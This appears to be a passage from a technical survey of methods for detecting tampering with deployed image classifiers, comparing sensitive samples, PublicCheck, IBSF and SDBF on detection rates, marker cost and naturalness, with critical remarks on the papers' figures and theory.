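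| Queries needed | Ordinary images | Sensitive samples chosen at random | Sensitive samples chosen by neuron cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 332 | 14 | 4 |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 309 | 11 | 3 |
| Compression | 502 | 78 | 31 |

The largest reduction in queries was 103-fold, from 309 to three. Most of it came from editing the images, which cut the number to 11. For the trojan and for compression, the total reduction was 16- to 19-fold.

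The two sets of results for compression are inconsistent. In the set of miss rates, eight markers miss compression in 0.04% of checks, but the fuller table of query counts lists 18 markers for a miss rate of 0.1%. The claim of more than 99.95% detection with fewer than ten markers depends on the first set.

A miss rate of one in 100 million is also weaker evidence about future attacks than it seems. He et al. measured it by repeating the experiment 100 million times, and they could hardly have retrained a tampered model each time. The rate most likely reflects how often different selections of markers missed the same few tampered models.

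Some of these alterations were also easy to detect without special markers. Detecting the trojan attack with a miss rate of one in 100 million took 74 ordinary images, which by the independence formula implies that about 22% of ordinary images changed label. The figure was between 3% and 6% for the other three attacks, and below 2% in TamperNN's tests on digits, excluding the trojans. Sensitive samples did less well in later experiments. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found that they changed label only slightly more often than ordinary inputs, and much less often than markers deliberately placed near the boundary.

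To test changes other than known attacks, He and colleagues added random noise to varying shares of the weights in the single-layer face classifier, which distinguishes 40 people. They detected more than 95% of the changes when the noise affected 1% of the weights. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the changes to individual weights were probably large.

They also considered an attacker who knows the method but not the owner's markers. This attacker generates sensitive samples from the original model and fine-tunes the tampered model on them, hoping to make it respond normally to the owner's markers too. This made the tampering easier to detect in both poisoning attacks. With one marker, the miss rate fell from 12.26% to 4.82% in one attack and from 2.20% to 0.02% in the other. He and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which moved the model still further from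 the original. The test covers only attackers who try to hide by retraining, not those who try to recognise the markers as they arrive.

### Detection when the service returns more than one label

He and colleagues repeated the tests for services that return more information. These are the detection rates they report in *VerIDeep* for a single marker:

| Reply | Trojan | Stop sign misread as any other sign | Stop sign misread as a speed limit | Compression |
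|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | 94.1% | 87.68% | 97.90% | 50.29% |
| Top three labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the top label, two decimals | 99.6% | 88.76% | 100% | 49.79% |
| Probabilities of all classes, two decimals | 100% | 88.76% | 100% | 71.21% |

With the top three labels, one query was enough to detect every attack. The ordered list of labels changes if the first and second classes swap places, the second and third swap, or the fourth overtakes the third. A marker with a wide margin between its first and second classes can still have a near tie lower down, so the verifier has more chances to notice a small shift in the logits.

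Rounded probabilities sometimes detected fewer changes than labels did. In the traffic sign model, most probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero, which hid changes that the order of the labels would have revealed. In the compressed model, most of the top probabilities rounded to 100%. With two markers, the top label alone detected compression 84.68% of the time, while its probability detected it only 69.92% of the time. A label and its probability together cannot hold less information than the label alone, so He and colleagues must have compared only the rounded probabilities in that test. A verifier who receives both should compare both.

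The method would work best with precise probabilities, because G measures changes in the probabilities themselves. If a service returned them without rounding, even a marker with a wide margin could reveal a small change.

### Searching with a constraint solver

Gradient ascent starts from one image and may stop at a poor local maximum. Its clipping step also requires the allowed images to form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two allowed images is also allowed. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) replaces gradient ascent with a constraint solver, a program that takes logical and arithmetical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The allowed images can then form any set that the owner can describe to the solver, and the result does not depend on a good starting point.

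Docena and colleagues look for an input that is sensitive enough, rather than the most sensitive one. They encode the network, a likely form of the attack, and a minimum change of 0.01 in output probability. This threshold allows for harmless rounding differences between machines. Because of these differences, they dispute He and colleagues' guarantee of zero false positives. For a trojan, they assume that 30% of the last layer's weights rise by 0.05 to 0.25 and that the rest fall or stay the same. An owner has to write a new description for each type of attack.

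They tested the idea on a network with 60 hidden neurons that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs in 14-by-14-pixel greyscale images. The solver took about a minute to find a marker. The trojan changed the network's probability for the marker by 7.44 percentage points, while switching between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic changed it by less than a thousandth of a point. A verifier who sees only the label would notice the trojan's change only if the original probability was within 7.44 points of one half.

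The main obstacle is the number of cases. Each hidden neuron either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so 60 neurons give 2⁶⁰ possible combinations. Docena and colleagues run the training images through the network and count how often each neuron is in each state. They then simplify the problem by fixing every neuron in its more common state. If the solver finds no answer, they free the least predictable neuron and try again. With this method they could solve five of their six test networks, up from two. The largest of the five had 120 hidden neurons, and a network with 180 exhausted the computer's resources, so the method is far from practical for a network like VGG-16.

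### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, also look for inputs whose predictions change greatly when the weights change, but they search more widely than gradient ascent does. They first train a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses images into short lists of numbers and another rebuilds images from them. They then search over such lists instead of over all possible arrangements of pixels.

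The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the sensitivities of the candidates tried so far. It uses the model to pick the next candidate, either because its predicted sensitivity is high or because little is known about its part of the space. Unlike gradient ascent, it can move to a distant region when the current one stops yielding improvements. The aim is to find a single marker sensitive enough to replace several queries. In their published code, Kuttichira and colleagues compare the marker's detection rate with those of a random training image and of *VerIDeep*, which they classify as a local search. They later published a journal article on the approach, *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

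## PublicCheck: checks that any customer can run on an untrusted provider

Making sensitive samples requires the original model's weights and gradients. In the method of He and colleagues, the customer generates the markers locally with the correct model. PublicCheck, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, is for customers who have only had access to the model through a provider's API. They fetch a few ready-made markers from a server, send them to the provider and compare the labels. An early version of the paper, *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), called the design "double black-box" because neither making nor using the markers requires access to the model's internals.

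### Private and public verification

Wang and colleagues describe a market with four parties. A developer trains the model, an agent (the broker mentioned earlier) licenses it and sells access, a provider hosts it, and customers pay for its predictions. Customers are harmed if the provider or an intruder alters the model, and they have no copy of the original to compare with. An honest provider also benefits from a check, because it can show that the model is intact by answering five queries, which takes less work than hashing a large file at short intervals.

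In private verification, only honest parties hold the markers. Sensitive samples and hashes of the weights are both private methods. In public verification, anyone can obtain markers, including the provider, who only needs to sign up as a customer. This makes the markers much harder to design, because a provider who knows a marker and its recorded label can return that label regardless of what the deployed model predicts.

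Wang and colleagues therefore set three requirements for markers. Markers must take little computation to generate, since a public service needs a constant supply of new ones. They must look natural, a property Wang and colleagues call smoothness, because a provider who can spot a marker among ordinary queries can treat it differently. They must also resist counterfeiting, so that a provider who has collected many old markers cannot use them to train an altered model to give the right labels for future ones.

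### The verification server and single-use markers

A verification server, independent of the provider, stores the markers and their recorded labels. To run a check, a customer downloads a few markers with their labels, queries the provider's API with the markers and looks for any returned label that differs from the recorded one. The customer doesn't need data, a model or knowledge of how to construct markers.

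The server gives out each marker only once. After that, the provider may know the marker, either from posing as a customer or from a real customer's query, so a matching label on a second use would prove very little. The server can also limit how many checks each customer may run, which slows down anyone trying to collect markers. Wang and colleagues give ten checks a day as an example.

At that limit, with five markers per check, 1,000 customers could use 50,000 markers a day. Each marker needs a label from the original model, and the deployed model cannot supply it because it is the one being tested. The agent must therefore either make a very large stock of markers before uploading the model or keep a trusted copy to label new ones later.

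Public verification still requires customers to trust the server that supplies the markers. A dishonest server could pass its markers to the provider in advance, or give customers wrong labels and make an intact model look altered. The server also holds sensitive material, because the developer sends it an encrypted sample of data for the network that generates the markers. Bai and colleagues' method also relies on a trusted third party to store and distribute markers.

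### Building a marker from a latent code

PublicCheck makes its markers with an autoencoder, the kind of network pair that Kuttichira and colleagues used for their search. The short list of numbers that passes from its encoder to its decoder is the image's latent code. Wang and colleagues alter the code instead of the pixels, in the following steps:

1. The agent takes a training image, and the encoder turns it into a latent code z.
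2. The agent adds a small change Δz to part of the code, decodes the result and asks the original model for a prediction. A search finds the smallest change that gives the decoded image a different label. Its size is μ.
3. The agent draws new changes at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and decodes an image for each.
4. A filter discards the images that do not look natural enough.
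5. The agent picks one of the remaining images at random and stores it with the original model's label.

The agent repeats this with other training images to place markers near different parts of the boundary. Wang and colleagues call them encysted samples because they enclose the boundary from both sides. An inner sample keeps the label of its source image, and an outer sample has a different one.

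Which part of the code the agent changes affects how natural the result looks. For handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder so that each number in the code controls one property of the digit, such as how crooked it is. Changing that number makes the digit slightly more crooked, without the speckle that pixel-level edits can leave. For photographs, they used an autoencoder with a codebook, a fixed dictionary of image features that the decoder combines into a picture. The version for faces has one codebook for shape and style and another for texture, colour and background. The agent changes only the texture part, so the face keeps its shape.

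To find μ, the agent minimises the loss

L = max(0, log p_y − max_{c≠y} log p_c)

where p_y is the probability of the original label y and the second term covers the most likely other class. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. As long as the label is still y, then, L is simply the margin, and it reaches zero on the decision boundary.

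Without gradients, the agent has to estimate which changes reduce L. It tries several random changes to μ, queries the model on each and moves μ towards those that gave a smaller L. Wang and colleagues say that this generally takes fewer than 100 rounds, because there is usually only one number to adjust.

This search needs the class probabilities, although the later check needs only the top label. If the agent's copy returns only labels, the agent can use a simpler search, increasing the change in small steps until the label switches. This is close to the greedy search that Wang and colleagues offer as an alternative.

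The noise scale σ controls how close the markers lie to the boundary. Suppose a digit changes from "1" to "7" when its code has moved by 0.83, and tampering shifts that switching point to 0.87. Only markers between 0.83 and 0.87 flip. About 29% of the random draws fall in that range with σ = 0.05, but only about 3% do with σ = 0.5. If tampering lowered the switching point to 0.79, the markers between 0.79 and 0.83 would flip instead, in the same proportions.

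Wang and colleagues also tested a variant for an agent who has training data. The agent trains a substitute for the original model, tampers with a copy of the substitute, and looks for the smallest latent change that makes the two disagree. Like WGHT, it imitates tampering to find inputs whose classification tampering changes. With one marker, this variant raised the detection rate for backdoors by 22% on digits and by about 11% on small colour photographs. With five markers, both variants detected all the tampering in the tests, so Wang and colleagues prefer the simpler one, which assumes less about the model.

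### Detection of backdoors and pruning

The tests covered four datasets. LeNet, a five-layer network, classified MNIST digits. ResNet-18, a larger network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes of objects and animals. Wang and colleagues added CIFAR-100 to test the method on 100 classes. VGG-16 classified faces from the FFHQ collection as male or female.

The PublicCheck experiments used three backdoor attacks. BadNet is the usual attack described earlier, here with 10% of the training images poisoned. TrojanNN designs a trigger that produces a strong response in chosen neurons, then retrains the model to link that trigger to the attacker's label. The clean-label attack keeps the correct labels on the poisoned images, so a person who inspects the training data finds nothing wrong. Each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The experiments also included tampering by pruning,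 as described earlier.

| Dataset | Backdoors, 2 markers | Pruning, 2 markers | Either, 5 markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 93% | about 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 98.6% | 100% |
| FFHQ faces | almost 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

Randomly chosen ordinary images detected the backdoors only 10–20% of the time. Making a marker set also takes very little data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, seven markers made from images of a single class were enough for 100% detection, as were five markers made from images of five classes.

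Wang and colleagues conclude that detection improves when the model is more complex and has more classes, because this makes its boundary more complicated. With one marker, the detection rate rose from 76% on CIFAR-10 to over 88% on CIFAR-100 for backdoors, and from 57% to over 90% for pruning. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the face classifier has only two classes, yet the check detected its backdoors almost perfectly with two markers.

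The PublicCheck paper also compares its method with sensitive samples on a compressed CIFAR-10 classifier. Using two markers, PublicCheck detected the compression 98% of the time, while sensitive samples detected it about 84.4% of the time. The paper suggests that sensitive samples rely on much the same signals that pruning uses to choose which connections to remove, so the removed weights tend to be ones those samples hardly respond to.

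However, the 84.4% figure matches the result that He and colleagues published for two markers on their own compressed classifier, a miss rate of 15.56%. They compressed it by reducing the weights to 8 bits, whereas PublicCheck's compression removed connections. Wang and colleagues say they used the same settings for both methods, but the match suggests that they may have copied the older figure. If so, they compared the methods on two different kinds of tampering.

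The next table shows how the noise scale affects detection and the time needed to make one marker on a laptop with a graphics processor.

| Noise scale σ | 1 marker | 2 markers | 3 markers | 4 markers | Markers for 100% | Time per digit | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 5 | 7.1 s | 44.4 s |
| 0.05 | 59.0% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 5 | 2.3 s | 9.1 s |
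| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 7 | 1.2 s | 4.8 s |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 66.4% | 79.8% | 9 | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |

These markers do not appear to flip independently. If one marker detects tampering 59% of the time, two independent markers would detect it 83% of the time, but the table lists 94.9%. At the same noise scale, the second marker reduces the miss rate from 41% to 5.1%, the third only to 3.2%, and the fourth to 0.6%. These uneven steps would make sense if the markers came in pairs, one from each side of the boundary, because a shift in either direction would then tend to flip one of the two. But this explanation is a guess, since the paper describes choosing the markers at random.

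Each rate of 100% is an average over 1,000 repetitions, and a method that never fails in 1,000 independent trials may still have a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. As in the tests of sensitive samples, the repetitions varied the markers but not the attacks. The attacks were also not subtle. The listed backdoor settings include 50 rounds of retraining, which could move the boundary considerably.

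Smaller changes are harder to detect. Hoque and colleagues ran an adapted version of the published PublicCheck code on other networks and found that 29% of markers flipped on average, compared with 7% of ordinary images. The marker flip rate was about 50% for BadNet backdoors but only 2.5% when the attacker fine-tuned just the last layer. If markers flip independently, five of them would detect last-layer fine-tuning about 12% of the time.

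Wang and colleagues report no false alarms. They also retrained the network on the same data from different random starting weights, and five markers always distinguished the new copies from the original. An authorised update therefore makes an agent's old markers useless, even if the new model is just as good.

### The cost of making markers

The paper's two headline figures, 100% detection with five queries and about one second to make a marker, come from different settings. Five queries were enough at σ = 0.05 or below, where a marker for the face classifier takes about nine seconds to make. Making a marker takes about one second at σ = 0.5, where the check needs nine markers.

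Noisier markers can still save the agent time. Nine digit markers at σ = 0.5 take 4.5 seconds to make, while five at σ = 0.05 take 11.5 seconds, but the customer has to pay for four more queries. Generation time may matter more than the price of queries for a large public service, but less for a customer who pays for each prediction.

Sensitive samples took much longer to make in the same tests. Generating 100 of them for face images took 2,965 seconds and selecting the best ten took another 725, or 369 seconds for each marker kept. Wang and colleagues compare this with about one second for PublicCheck. At the noise scale they used for their main detection results, PublicCheck is about 40 times faster. Without the selection step, a sensitive sample takes only about 30 seconds.

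Whether single-use markers are practical depends on these times. To supply 50,000 face markers a day at nine seconds each, an agent would need five or six graphics processors running continuously. At 369 seconds each, it would need more than 200. Neither figure includes training the autoencoder, which takes hours for large images but happens only once. An autoencoder trained on one collection of faces can also serve other face classifiers. The check itself takes less than 0.2 seconds per marker.

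Bai and colleagues later timed the methods on other hardware. For ResNet-50 and the more varied photographs of ImageNet, a PublicCheck marker took 17 seconds and a sensitive sample 141 seconds. Their own method, which uses gradients, took four seconds. PublicCheck is therefore faster than sensitive samples, but working without gradients does not in itself save time.

### How natural the markers look

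PublicCheck's filter measures naturalness with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on how an image-recognition network represents them. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than a comparison of pixels does. The agent takes about ten reference images from each class and computes the average distance between them. A candidate passes only if its distance to every reference image in its predicted class is below that average. Many real photographs would fail this test, because they would be further than average from at least one of the ten.

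Roughly 25% of PublicCheck's candidates passed, compared with 1% of sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, making a single sensitive sample that passes would take more than an hour. The finished markers were close to the original images, with an average LPIPS distance of about 0.05. Training the autoencoder on less data barely affected detection but reduced image quality. Cutting its share of the training data from 20% to 5% increased the reconstruction error by 63%, although extra training with modified images and with predictions from the original classifier recovered the lost quality.

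Bai and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about appearance. They displayed ImageNet photographs beside the markers each method made from them. The sensitive samples and their own markers were almost indistinguishable from the original photographs, but PublicCheck's had visible changes, such as a wolf's distorted eye. They attribute this to PublicCheck's generative model, which alters the content of a picture, while the other methods add faint noise to its pixels.

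The groups disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared a marker with its source image, which a provider normally does not have. A face with a slightly different skin texture would fail that comparison but still look like an ordinary query. But a viewer can notice a distorted eye without seeing the original.

The choice of images probably matters too. PublicCheck's best images come from collections with a single subject, such as faces, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing generative models do worse on mixed collections. ImageNet is among the most mixed standard datasets. An agent with a face or digit classifier can therefore expect more natural markers than one with a general-purpose image classifier.

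A provider may still be able to detect a marker that looks natural. Wang and colleagues found that several detectors could not reliably tell their markers from ordinary queries, but Hoque and colleagues later showed that a provider who knows the method can recognise about 98% of the markers.

### When API-only generation is useful

PublicCheck's standard procedure avoids a problem that Bai and colleagues warn about, which is that markers made through an API may record a model that has already been altered. Its algorithm takes the licensed model and the deployed model as separate inputs and gets the labels from the licensed one. Someone could still alter the agent's copy on its way from the developer, but the agent can check for this by comparing the file's hash with one from the developer, even if the file is encrypted and its weights are unreadable.

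The warning does apply to another use that Wang and colleagues propose, in which outsiders without the weights run regular checks. If they have no trusted copy, they must take their reference labels from the running service. Suppose a provider compresses a model in January and a customer records its labels in February. A check in March compares the compressed model with itself and finds no difference, because the customer's record can reveal only changes made after February.

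Bai and colleagues also argue that the owner can make the markers with white-box access. This argument is strong when the owner takes part and the model has usable gradients, because the owner then has no reason to ignore information that could produce better markers.

Sometimes, though, nobody available can use the weights. An agent's licensed copy is often a protected or encrypted program. The agent can query it freely and trust its answers, but cannot open it to compute a gradient. Some classifiers have no useful gradients, even for their owners. A decision tree, for instance, sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged.

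Because markers can be generated through the API alone, a third party can also compare two running services, for example to help decide whether one company has copied another's model. The third party can make markers on one service and send them to the other without permission to inspect either. Neither model has to be an untouched original, because the comparison only tests whether the two behave alike.

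## IBSF and SDBF: markers where several classes meet

PublicCheck searches for the point where an image changes from one class to another, so its markers usually lie between two classes. Intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting (IBSF), introduced by Bai and colleagues in 2024, places markers where K classes meet, with K as high as 500. When ten classes tie for the highest logit, a small change to the model can put any of the other nine ahead of the recorded class, compared with only one in a two-way tie. SDBF (2025) keeps the K-way ties and also favors markers with large logits.

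### Where K classes meet

A K-way boundary is a place in input space where K classes tie for the highest probability. The tie must satisfy K − 1 equations, such as z₁ = z₂ and z₂ = z₃ for three classes. If the inputs are points in a plane, two classes meet along a line, three meet at a point, and four generally do not meet. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the nine equations of a ten-way tie still leave 3,063 independent directions in which an input can move slightly without breaking the tie.

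This does not guarantee that a ten-way tie lies close to a given photograph, but Bai and colleagues infer from adversarial examples that one usually does. An attacker can push almost any image into almost any chosen class with a barely noticeable change, so a similarly small change should be able to bring an image to a point where several chosen classes tie.

Bai and colleagues describe two earlier methods that look for inputs to which the model gives every class the same probability. AID (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) does this by minimising the variance of the logits, and decision-based fragile watermarking (Yin and colleagues, 2023) by minimising the variance of the probabilities. (A fragile watermark breaks when someone changes the model.) The markers from both methods therefore resemble IBSF markers with K equal to the total number of classes. Bai and colleagues consider their own objective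 more efficient, but their experiments include neither of these methods.

### Maximising partial entropy

IBSF looks for an image x that maximises

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum covers only K chosen classes. By default, these are the K classes that the model considers most likely for the source image. If the sum covers every class, H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. In a model with four classes, a prediction of 97% for one class and 1% for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. An even split has an entropy of 1.39, which is log 4 and the highest possible value.

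Bai and colleagues call H partial entropy because it includes only the K chosen classes. If K is three or more, H is highest when each chosen class has a probability of 1/K and the other classes have a probability of zero.

K = 2 is an exception, so Hoque and colleagues claim the even split only for K of at least three. The term −p log p peaks at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, and two classes can both have that probability. In a model with many classes, the best marker for K = 2 therefore gives each chosen class 37% and leaves 26% for the rest. It still lies on the boundary between the two chosen classes, but a third class's probability may be close to theirs. Three classes cannot have 37% each, since the total would exceed 100%, so the best marker for K = 3 splits the probability evenly.

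The owner edits a natural image by projected gradient ascent, as for sensitive samples, but moves the pixels in the direction that increases H. If a step takes the image further than ε from the original, the algorithm pulls it back to distance ε and continues, whereas the search for a sensitive sample stops.

In symbols, one round is

xₖ₊₁ = Clip_ε(xₖ + η ∇H(xₖ))

where η sets the step size, k here counts the rounds, and Clip_ε enforces the limit. In their tests of the method, Hoque and colleagues set ε to 5, measured as a straight-line distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a typical change of 0.013 per value, or about three of the 255 steps of brightness.

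In the classifier with two weights, g is −0.70 at (0.10, 0.20). With η = 1, successive rounds bring g to −0.39, −0.20, −0.10 and −0.05. The steps shrink because the slope of the entropy is zero at an exact tie, so this marker approaches the boundary without crossing it and keeps its original label. In a real network, a step may carry the image across the boundary. If the owner had set ε to 0.3, the marker would have stopped at g = −0.28, short of the boundary, which is 0.49 from the starting point.

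### What the entropy argument leaves out

Bai and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument. They start from the expected sensitivity S(x), the average divergence between the original prediction and the one after tampering, and they measure divergence by cross-entropy. If tampering changes the probability of class i from pᵢ to pᵢ + Δpᵢ, this gives

S(x) = E[ −Σᵢ (pᵢ + Δpᵢ) log pᵢ ]

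They then assume that tampering is equally likely to move the nearby boundary in any direction, so that each Δpᵢ averages zero. The terms with Δpᵢ drop out and leave

S(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is the entropy of the original prediction. At a K-way tie it equals log K, or 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. Bai and colleagues conclude that markers become more sensitive as K grows and that the best possible marker is one where all classes tie.

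The formula no longer depends on the tampering. If nobody alters the model, every Δpᵢ is zero, but S(x) still equals the entropy. A marker at a ten-way tie therefore has a "sensitivity" of 2.30 even when the model hasn't changed. This happens because the cross-entropy of two identical predictions equals the entropy of the prediction, which a measure of change would have to subtract.

*Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, an earlier abstract of the work by Bai, He and colleagues, defines sensitivity by the changes in cross-entropy loss that tampering causes. Subtracting the untouched model's value from the formula above does not fix the argument, because under the same assumption the average increase is exactly zero for every input, on a boundary or far from one. The assumption is also doubtful for confident predictions, since a probability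 of 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise.

Some of the same researchers later criticized the existing theory. In an early abstract for SDBF, Bai and colleagues called boundary-based methods conceptual and said they did not explain why inputs near the boundary are more sensitive. The published abstract omits that criticism.

A different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does fall to zero when two predictions agree. Suppose tampering adds to each logit an independent random shift with mean zero and a small variance σ². The expected divergence between the old and new predictions is then approximately

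½ σ² (1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

and at a K-way tie this becomes ½ σ² (1 − 1/K). This calculation does not come from the IBSF paper, but it supports the same advice. Sensitivity still rises with K, although it levels off instead of growing without limit as log K does.

### A simpler prediction for labels

A verifier who sees only labels needs to know how often they flip, and a still simpler calculation, also not from Bai and colleagues, gives an estimate. Suppose K classes tie exactly, the tampering shifts their logits without favouring any of them, and all other classes stay behind. Each of the K classes is then equally likely to come out on top. The recorded class does so with probability 1/K, and the label flips with probability

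1 − 1/K

This is 50% for K = 2, 75% for K = 4 and 90% for K = 10. Going from two classes to ten adds 40 percentage points, but going from ten to 100 adds only nine.

If markers flip independently, s markers at K-way ties all miss the tampering with probability K⁻ˢ = exp(−s log K), where log K is the entropy at the tie. A check therefore needs fewer markers when the entropy is higher. For 99% confidence, it needs seven markers at two-way ties and two at ten-way ties.

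Real markers will flip more or less often than this estimate. A marker that is only close to a tie still has some margin, which lowers the flip rate. The flip rate can exceed 1 − 1/K if the tampering tends to push markers away from their recorded classes, or if it is strong enough to make the classifier predict classes outside the tie.

### Detection rates in the IBSF tests

Bai and colleagues tested IBSF on three image collections, using a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network for the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB, and DenseNet121 for ImageNet. They compared it with sensitive samples and PublicCheck, generating 1,000 markers for each method. They tested six kinds of tampering: two types of backdoor, pruning, a single bit flip, and the two attacks that mislabel one training image, one of which fine-tunes every layer and the other only the last.

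They ran each attack ten times, producing ten altered models. For each model, they drew at random from the 1,000 markers and compared the labels, repeating the draw 100 times. Each detection rate is therefore an average over 1,000 tests. With one marker per test, the detection rate estimates the flip rate.

The attack that fine-tunes only the last layer to misclassify one image, which Bai and colleagues call the targeted attack, was among the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, a single IBSF marker detected it 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10, compared with the 50% and 90% predicted by the simple calculation. Lower rates would be expected if some markers have margins too wide for such a small change. But the ratio between the measured rates is 1.83, close to the predicted 1.8. These results suggest that the tampering was strong enough to affect a little over 70% of the markers and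 that those markers behaved as predicted, though two measurements cannot rule out a coincidence.

Later tests on ImageNet, which accompany SDBF, give more values of K. These are the detection rates for one IBSF marker:

| K | Predicted, 1 − 1/K | Last-layer fine-tuning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56.3% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 75% | 68.9% | 88.2% |
| 6 | 83.3% | 79.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
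| 10 | 90% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

For last-layer fine-tuning, the prediction is off by at most about six percentage points. For backdoors it fails at small K, where 84.9% of the two-way markers changed labels instead of the predicted half. The retraining that installs a backdoor may change many logits by large amounts. If two classes tie with logits of 10 and a hundred others have logits of about 7, random shifts of about 3 will often put one of the hundred on top. The number of tied classes would then matter little, which fits the small rise from 84.9% to 91.2%. The retraining may also have pushed most markers in the same direction, as probably happened with TamperNN's adversarial markers. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

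K-way ties are therefore most useful for detecting small changes to the model, since an ordinary two-way boundary already works well for large ones.

IBSF's advantage over the older methods was greatest at high K. At K = 2, it performed about as well as PublicCheck, which also looks for boundaries between two classes. At K = 10, it detected the targeted attack 132% more often than PublicCheck on CIFAR-10, which implies a rate of about 28% for PublicCheck, and 89% more often on traffic signs. Sensitive samples beat IBSF at K = 2 on one of the backdoor attacks, by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on traffic signs. Bai and colleagues explain that this attack heavily changes the last layer, where sensitive samples are particularly responsive to changes. At K = 10, IBSF beat sensitive samples by up to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on traffic signs.

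With five markers, IBSF detected every kind of tampering in every test, as long as K was above 8 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and above 6 on ImageNet. Sensitive samples and PublicCheck sometimes missed the attacks based on one mislabelled image.

The perfect score is hard to reconcile with the rate for one marker. If a single marker detects the targeted attack 65.2% of the time, five markers drawn at random should all miss it in about 0.5% of tests. Differences between the ten altered models could only increase that figure. Bai and colleagues may have rounded the result, or the draws may have been lucky.

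With only ten altered models per attack, a check that detects all ten could still miss up to 26% of attacks of that kind, at 95% confidence.

A smaller K can be better for the owner. A classifier with ten classes has only one ten-way tie, but 210 combinations of six classes that might tie. Bai and colleagues argue that these combinations give the owner more varied markers, which makes it harder for an attacker who has obtained some of them to evade the rest.

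### The time needed to make a marker

Bai and colleagues timed the three methods on one graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. The table shows the seconds needed for each marker.

| Network and images | IBSF | PublicCheck | Sensitive samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 3.91 | 17.12 | 141.36 |
| ViT-L-32, ImageNet | 8.41 | 18.12 | 193.21 |

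At the ResNet50 rates, 1,000 markers would take a little over an hour with IBSF, nearly five hours with PublicCheck and 39 hours with sensitive samples. IBSF also used the least memory, 0.82 gigabytes per ResNet50 marker, compared with 4.21 for PublicCheck and 7.06 for sensitive samples.

Sensitive samples are slow to generate, partly because they require differentiating twice. They are also hard to generate in batches, because the method needs each image's weight gradient separately, and standard software normally sums these gradients over the batch. The IBSF objective depends only on the model's output, so the owner needs one ordinary gradient per step and can optimize many images together.

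IBSF's speed advantage over PublicCheck shrinks for the largest network, ViT-L-32. This network has about twelve times as many weights as ResNet50, and IBSF took more than twice as long on it as on ResNet50, while PublicCheck took only 6% longer. This is probably because PublicCheck needs no gradients from the classifier.

### SDBF and steep boundaries

Two markers can have the same margin and still respond differently to tampering. SDBF (steep-decision-boundary fingerprinting) tries to use this difference. A boundary is steep where the model's outputs change quickly. Bai and colleagues present SDBF as combining the boundary-based and gradient-based approaches.

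Hoque and colleagues give the loss, which the owner minimises, as

L(x) = Var(z) − λ ‖z‖

where z is the list of the K highest logits, ‖z‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of squares), and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the K logits together, as AID does with all of them. Its sign matters, because maximising the variance would drive the logits apart and move the marker away from the boundary. The second term rewards large logits. Three logits of 4 and three logits of 8 both have zero variance, but the second set has twice the length and therefore a lower loss.

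Large logits have no effect on a label by themselves. If we add 4 to every logit in a model, all the probabilities stay the same. They are useful as a sign of something else, as a calculation for the last layer shows. The logit of class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the list of values that enter the last layer, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant for that class. With the weights fixed, the main ways to make logits large are to increase h or to align it better with the weights. If an attacker changes the weights by Δwᵢ and Δwⱼ, the gap between two logits changes by

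(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ) · h

so doubling h doubles the effect of the same attack. Sensitive samples also favour a large h, but only SDBF has a variance term to keep the margin small.

Suppose a marker has a margin of 0.1 between two classes, and tampering changes the gap by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The label flips 16% of the time. Doubling h at the same margin would raise the standard deviation to 0.2 and the flip rate to 31%. With ten times the original h, the label would flip 46% of the time. The rate approaches 50%, which is the rate for an exact two-way tie whatever the value of h, so greater steepness helps only when the tie is inexact.

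A steeper boundary may also make the tie harder to preserve when the marker is stored as an image, usually with 256 brightness levels for each colour. Rounding the pixels to those levels disturbs the tie more where the logits change quickly from one image to the next, and can leave a wider margin. Whether a steeper boundary helps therefore depends on which effect is larger, and the detection rates are the only way to tell.

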